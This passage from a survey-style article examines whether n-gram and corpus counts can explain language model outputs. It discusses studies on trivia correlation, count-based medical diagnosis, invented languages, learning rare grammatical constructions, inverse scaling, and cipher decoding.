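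More novel expressions were more likely to be creative. About 91% of the ratings for the most novel quarter still did not count as creative, though the writers found only about 7% of all expressions original. About a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average novelty, including "Even when you're here, you're not here", which one writer praised for conveying a narrator's emotional distance. In text from the two OLMo models, more novel expressions were less likely to fit their context, but human writing showed no such tendency.

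## Tasks on which corpus statistics predict the answer, and tasks on which they cannot

Language models now prove theorems that nobody had proved before. The corpus does not contain these proofs, but most of their tokens may still be easy to predict from n-gram counts, because proofs are full of stock phrases such as "it follows that". If counts predicted 95% of the tokens in a 2,000-token proof, the other 100 could still contain nearly all of the new mathematics.

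Simpler tasks have the same problem. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra", only the last word determines whether the answer is right. A predictor that matches a model on 80% of ordinary text could match it on all such words or almost none. To find out, researchers have to compare predictions from n-gram counts with the model's predictions on particular tasks.

### Question and answer in the same document

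The ∞-gram model suits question answering badly, because the words that matter in a question usually come many tokens before the answer. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, therefore counted pairs of phrases that occur in the same document, however far apart. They took example questions with their correct answers and paired each n-gram in the question with each n-gram in the answer. They kept the pairs that a separate neural network judged close in meaning, and counted them in the Pile:

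P(answer phrase | question phrase) = count(both in one document) / count(question phrase)

Suppose, for illustration, that "author of Dracula" occurs 2,000 times in the corpus and shares a document with "Bram Stoker" 1,500 of those times. The estimated probability of "Bram Stoker" is then 0.75. For each pair, Wang and colleagues also recorded the probability that a Pythia model assigned to the answer when given the question. They calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of probabilities over all the pairs in a test, then repeated the calculation with probabilities from the ∞-gram model in place of the pair estimates.

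| Task | Correlation with counts | In larger models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | Above 0.35 for pairs of 3-grams, below 0.25 for the ∞-gram model | Rises for pairs, falls for the ∞-gram model |
| Exam questions that need knowledge (part of MMLU) | Above 0.25 for pairs of 3-grams | Falls |
| Exam questions that need reasoning (part of MMLU) | Weaker for pairs of 3-grams | Falls |
| Translation from European languages (WMT) | Not significant | Not significant |
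| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Not significant | The two rankings disagree more |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely on memorization for facts and on generalization for translation and reasoning. This ordering is plausible, but even for trivia the rank correlation is only 0.35, which means the counts account for about 12% of the variation in the model's ranking. The counts also record how often phrases appear in the same document, which is a much looser statistic than how often particular words follow a phrase.

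The mathematics result is weak evidence about reasoning, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems, and a model that can't do a task may produce arbitrary probabilities. The translation evidence has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues take it as a sign of generalization that larger models wrote more phrase pairs that never share a document in the Pile. But they report the number of new pairs, and the smallest models hardly translated at all, so those models would have produced few correct pairs of any kind.

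Scores on all four tasks rose with the number of relevant pairs in the corpus, at least for models above 410 million parameters. Memorization could explain this, but so could a model learning a general skill better from more text. The translation task compares six languages, from Hungarian with the fewest pairs to French with the most, and almost any learner should do better on French.

In one of two attempts to get closer to cause and effect, Wang and colleagues estimated how much training on a given document lowers the loss on a test answer. They did this by checking whether the document and the answer push the model's weights in the same direction. Documents that contained both phrases of a pair helped more than documents with only the answer phrase, and the effect was largest for trivia. They looked at only 50 documents per test question, a small sample of the Pile.

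They also had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions for two of the tasks, once in phrases common in the corpus and once in rare ones. On trivia, all five models they tried did better with the common phrasing. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo got 36.4% right with the common phrasing and 29.8% with the rare phrasing. On school mathematics, the rare phrasing was better, but by at most 1.6 percentage points. Each task had only one prompt of each kind, so something else about the wording could explain the differences.

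*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* measured how the correlation between the ∞-gram model's predictions on trivia and those of Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters changed during training. The correlation rose to a peak and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on trivia improved mainly after the peak.

This may be because the lookup matched four tokens or fewer in 72% of cases. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that on trivia the larger models followed the ∞-gram model less closely and the document-level pairs more closely. Models seem to get better at trivia by connecting the answer with distant words in the question. Counts can capture some of that connection, but only if someone chooses the right words to count.

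### A count-based diagnosis

*Counting Clues* (Jia, Pu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether counts alone could do a task, which a correlation doesn't show. The task was to answer 719 questions from US medical licensing exams, each describing a patient and asking for the most likely of five diagnoses.

GPT-4o first reduced each description to five short phrases, such as "double vision". Infini-gram then counted how often each diagnosis occurs in a corpus, and how often it occurs within 1,000 tokens of each phrase. A diagnosis *d* gets the score

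score(*d*) = Σ log count(*d* near phrase) − (*k* − 1) × log count(*d*)

where the sum runs over the *k* phrases that describe symptoms the patient has. (Jia and colleagues add 0.001 to every count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.) This is a Naive Bayes classifier. It starts from how common the diagnosis is, multiplies by the share of its mentions that come near each symptom, and treats the symptoms as independent of one another.

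One patient has double vision and a drooping eyelid. The correct answer is myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, and the method ranks it first. In RedPajama, a public corpus modelled on the training data of Meta's first LLaMA models, "double vision" occurs near "myasthenia gravis" 5,363 times but near "amyotrophic lateral sclerosis" only 654 times, although the corpus mentions the latter disease about twice as often.

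The method got 46.7% of the questions right with counts from Dolma, compared with 20% for guessing. OLMo Instruct 7B, a language model trained on Dolma, got 44.1%. The method got 44.5% with counts from RedPajama, and LLaMA 65B got 47.0%. Neither difference is large for a test of this length, since the 2.6 points between OLMo and the Dolma counts come to about 19 questions.

Equal scores would be strong evidence that OLMo diagnoses by association if the two got the same questions right. They mostly don't:

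| | OLMo right | OLMo wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counts right | 24.8% | 21.9% |
| Counts wrong | 19.3% | 34.0% |

OLMo and this calculation are both right on 24.8% of the questions, barely more than the 20.6% expected if the two were unrelated. Differences in question difficulty alone should produce more overlap than that. OLMo therefore can't be doing this calculation, or anything very close to it.

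The two methods chose the same option on 38.3% of questions, including 13.5% where they made the same mistake. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 40% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choices among four wrong options. Some of this overlap may come from shared associations, and some may occur only because exam writers include one tempting wrong answer.

The method also relies on a capable language model for work that a corpus lookup can't do. GPT-4o reads the case and selects which details to look up. When Jia and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-32B, which is weaker at reading medical questions, accuracy with Dolma fell only to 44.0%.

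Accuracy was lower on the exam stages that test clinical reasoning (44.3%) than on the stage that tests basic science (51.2%), as expected of a method that only associates, though the small size of the gap is perhaps more surprising. The results show that association can earn marks on an exam. They don't show that stronger language models depend on it, because the models in the comparison were far from the best at such questions.

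Jia and colleagues combined the two sources by keeping the language model's answer if it was among the three ranked highest by the counts, and otherwise using the top-ranked one. This raised LLaMA's score from 47.0% to 50.8%. OLMo's score rose from 44.1% to 47.3%, but that gain was not statistically significant.

### Languages that exist only as descriptions

Medical text contains many sentences that link a disease to its symptoms, but researchers can design tasks whose correct answers hardly resemble anything in a corpus. Zimmerman and colleagues described invented languages in plain English and asked models to write in them without giving sample answers. They used GPT-4o, OLMo 2 32B, the base version of Llama 3 70B, and Qwen3-32B with and without its "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning first. They collected 50 outputs per rule in each of these five settings.

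One group of tasks uses pairs of letters that are rare in English. Some prompts listed the pairs but asked for an ordinary English story, and others presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. This table gives the median share of all letter pairs in the output that came from the list, after the researchers had removed text that wasn't part of the story:

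| Model | Ordinary story, no list | Ordinary story, list in the prompt | Story in the new language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3, thinking | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

The models' use of the letter pairs therefore depended on the instruction, and not just on seeing the pairs. But this is fairly weak evidence that they followed a grammar, because a model could get a high share by copying pairs from the list in any order. Llama, the only model not trained to follow instructions, used almost none of the pairs even when the task called for them.

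In another task, the model must add an irrelevant verb to each clause and mark it with "-qw". A stricter version requires the added verb to be unrelated in meaning to the original verb. Verbs that occur close together in English text tend to be related, so corpus statistics favour a related verb. In every model, the paired verbs were less alike in meaning under the stricter version. The models were less successful at marking the verbs, and they produced fewer correctly marked verbs under the stricter version.

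The hardest task is to translate sentences into digits and punctuation. The prompt gives about 17 rules in words. For example, 0 is a space, 8 means "cat" and 9 is the verb "to be". "Her mother's cat was happy" starts with 354, because 3 stands for a pronoun, 5 makes it female and 4 makes it possessive. The whole sentence becomes "354075608095!", where the exclamation mark expresses happiness.

A model can't produce the answer by copying from the prompt, because the prompt has "three" where the answer needs "3". Qwen3 in thinking mode sometimes gave the exact answer. Its outputs had a median similarity of 0.65 to the correct answer, on a scale where 1 means the two texts contain the same short character sequences in the same proportions. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored zero.

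Thinking mode probably makes such a task easier by splitting it into steps. Once a model has written down that "her" is 354, it can copy the number later, so the difficult predictions may happen in the reasoning rather than in the answer. Zimmerman and colleagues haven't yet analysed the reasoning texts.

One test used infini-gram to look up the most likely next token in eight corpora for 12 combinations of prompts and partly completed answers from two translation tasks. For 11 of the 12, no corpus's most likely token matched any part of the correct continuation. The exception was a shortened prompt for the digit language, where the predicted token still didn't match the first three characters of the answer.

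This rules out the ∞-gram model as an explanation of the correct answers, except that nobody outside the companies can search the training data of Qwen3 and GPT-4o, the models that did best on the digit task. The corpora include the training data of an OLMo 2 model, but OLMo failed that task. The Qwen3 and GPT-4o data seem very unlikely to contain this particular language. They may well contain puzzles with invented codes, which could teach a model how to handle one, but the model would then be using a general skill and not a count of what followed these tokens.

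On the easier translation task, which uses letters, outputs in all five settings were closer to the answer key than random strings were. This is weaker evidence of translation ability, because a model could beat random strings by repeating parts of the prompt.

### Learning a construction that is missing from the corpus

In 1957, Chomsky used the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" to argue that grammar doesn't depend on familiar word sequences. English speakers recognize the sentence as grammatical even though its words hardly ever occur together. Testing a language model on such sentences isn't conclusive, because the corpus still contains many other sentences with the same structure. A stricter test removes that structure from the text before the model is trained on it.

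Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. They searched the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus and found 2,448 of these phrases, in about 0.02% of the utterances. They deleted them, trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on the remaining text, and tested the models on 2,027 phrases of the same kind that people had rated as acceptable.

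Each test compares the correct phrase with four damaged versions. One swaps two words ("a five beautiful days"), and the other three leave out the article, the adjective or the number. A model passes only if it scores the correct phrase above all four. To compute the score, the phrase's probability under the model is divided by the probability expected from word frequencies alone, and the log of that ratio is divided by the phrase's length. This keeps a phrase from scoring higher just because its words are common.

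| Predictor and training text | Tests passed |
| --- | --- |
| Transformer, full corpus | 70% |
| Transformer, construction removed | 47% |
| Transformer, construction replaced by "five beautiful a days" | 43% |
| 2-gram and 4-gram models, full corpus | 0% |

Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, treating the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. If a model instead gave all five versions random scores, the correct one would score highest 20% of the time. The transformer trained without examples of the construction is well above both figures.

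The n-gram models do worse than chance because they are consistently wrong on at least one comparison. A likely reason is that an adjective rarely comes directly before a number in English. Leaving out either word removes the unlikely pair, which raises the score of the damaged phrase.

The search may have missed some examples, but it found 17 of the 18 in a sample that the researchers checked by hand. To test how much a model could learn from a few stray examples, they also ran a version in which they left 300 examples of an ungrammatical word order in the text. Their conclusions stayed the same.

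The transformers seem to have learned from related phrases such as "a few days is all we need", which also combines "a" with a plural noun and treats the whole as singular. When Misra and Mahowald removed both the construction and phrases that treat amounts as singular in this way, the unseen phrases became 36.5% less likely on average. Removing the same amount of other text had much less effect. Models that did see the construction learned it better from varied examples than from a few that recurred often, though a table of word counts would record a recurring phrase best.

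Exact counts clearly can't explain this result, because a 4-gram model that has recorded "a few days" has no evidence about "a beautiful five days". More abstract statistics might explain it. If a model groups "few" with "five", the related phrases become evidence for the missing ones, much as "the tired cat slept" could be evidence about a tired dog. The drop from 70% to 47% also shows that direct examples matter a great deal.

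### Mistakes in the direction of familiar text

Models that can use more than n-gram counts don't always do so. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, which awarded prizes to 11 of the 99 entries. In four of the winners, the prompt conflicts with text that models learned in training.

In the Resisting Correction task, the model must repeat a sentence exactly, including its mistakes. When a sentence contained "prios" for "priors", small models usually copied the error and larger ones more often corrected it. Even GPT-4 made such a correction in one example. In Memo Trap, the model must write a phrase that starts like a famous quotation but ends differently. For example, it might be given the opening "To be, or not to" and told to end the sentence with "swim". A longest-match lookup would continue with "be", so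 the corpus counts predict the wrong answer here.

McKenzie and colleagues' view that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt can't hold in general. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models than theirs and found that performance recovered on six of the 11 tasks. With one worked example in the prompt, performance did not keep falling with size on any of the 11.

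Later models also reason before they answer, and *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested several of them with increasing amounts of reasoning. On Resisting Correction, every model improved with longer reasoning. On Memo Trap, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini improved, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it, and extending the reasoning further made no difference.

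Language models still make mistakes on altered versions of well-known puzzles. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door he knows is empty, and switching to the remaining door doubles the chance of winning. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) changed the problem so that the contestant should stay, and several models still recommended switching. In the study's comparison of classic puzzles with disguised versions, models that answered without reasoning first did worst. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found the same kind of mistake in all 11 leading models it tested.

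*MatheMagic* (2025) used examples to teach Qwen models altered rules of arithmetic, then counted how often they gave the answer that is correct under the ordinary rules. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 kept going back to ordinary arithmetic even after many examples.

Only some of these mistakes are evidence of n-gram prediction. In Memo Trap, the wrong answer is the continuation found in the corpus. In the altered Monty Hall problem, a model has to identify the puzzle from its general description before it can reproduce the wrong solution. It has learned to associate a type of problem with an answer, and a table of short word sequences cannot store that association.

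Some of the best measurements come from ciphers. In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so with a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". Decoding follows the same steps whether or not the message is sensible. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that language models would still do better when the correct answer is probable text, because their training rewards predicting such text, and the experiments confirmed this.

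McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It correctly decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable. It also did better on probable answers when decoding Pig Latin, reversing lists of words or swapping certain words with their neighbours, and it used more tokens on improbable answers.

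How common a task is affected o1 much less than it affected earlier models. o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), although it needed far more tokens for the second letters. Differences in accuracy appeared when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was clearly better at putting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. When messages were less probable, it was better with a cipher that shifts letters by 13, which people often use to hide spoilers online, than with one that shifts them by 12.

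A preference for probable text is broader than a tendency to follow n-gram counts, because a sentence can be probable as a whole without containing any frequent phrase. This preference can be useful, as when someone reading a smudged letter guesses the sensible word. It can cause errors in decoding a cipher, where the rule fully determines the answer. McCoy and colleagues suggest that models could avoid these errors by running a program, which decodes nonsense as reliably as English.
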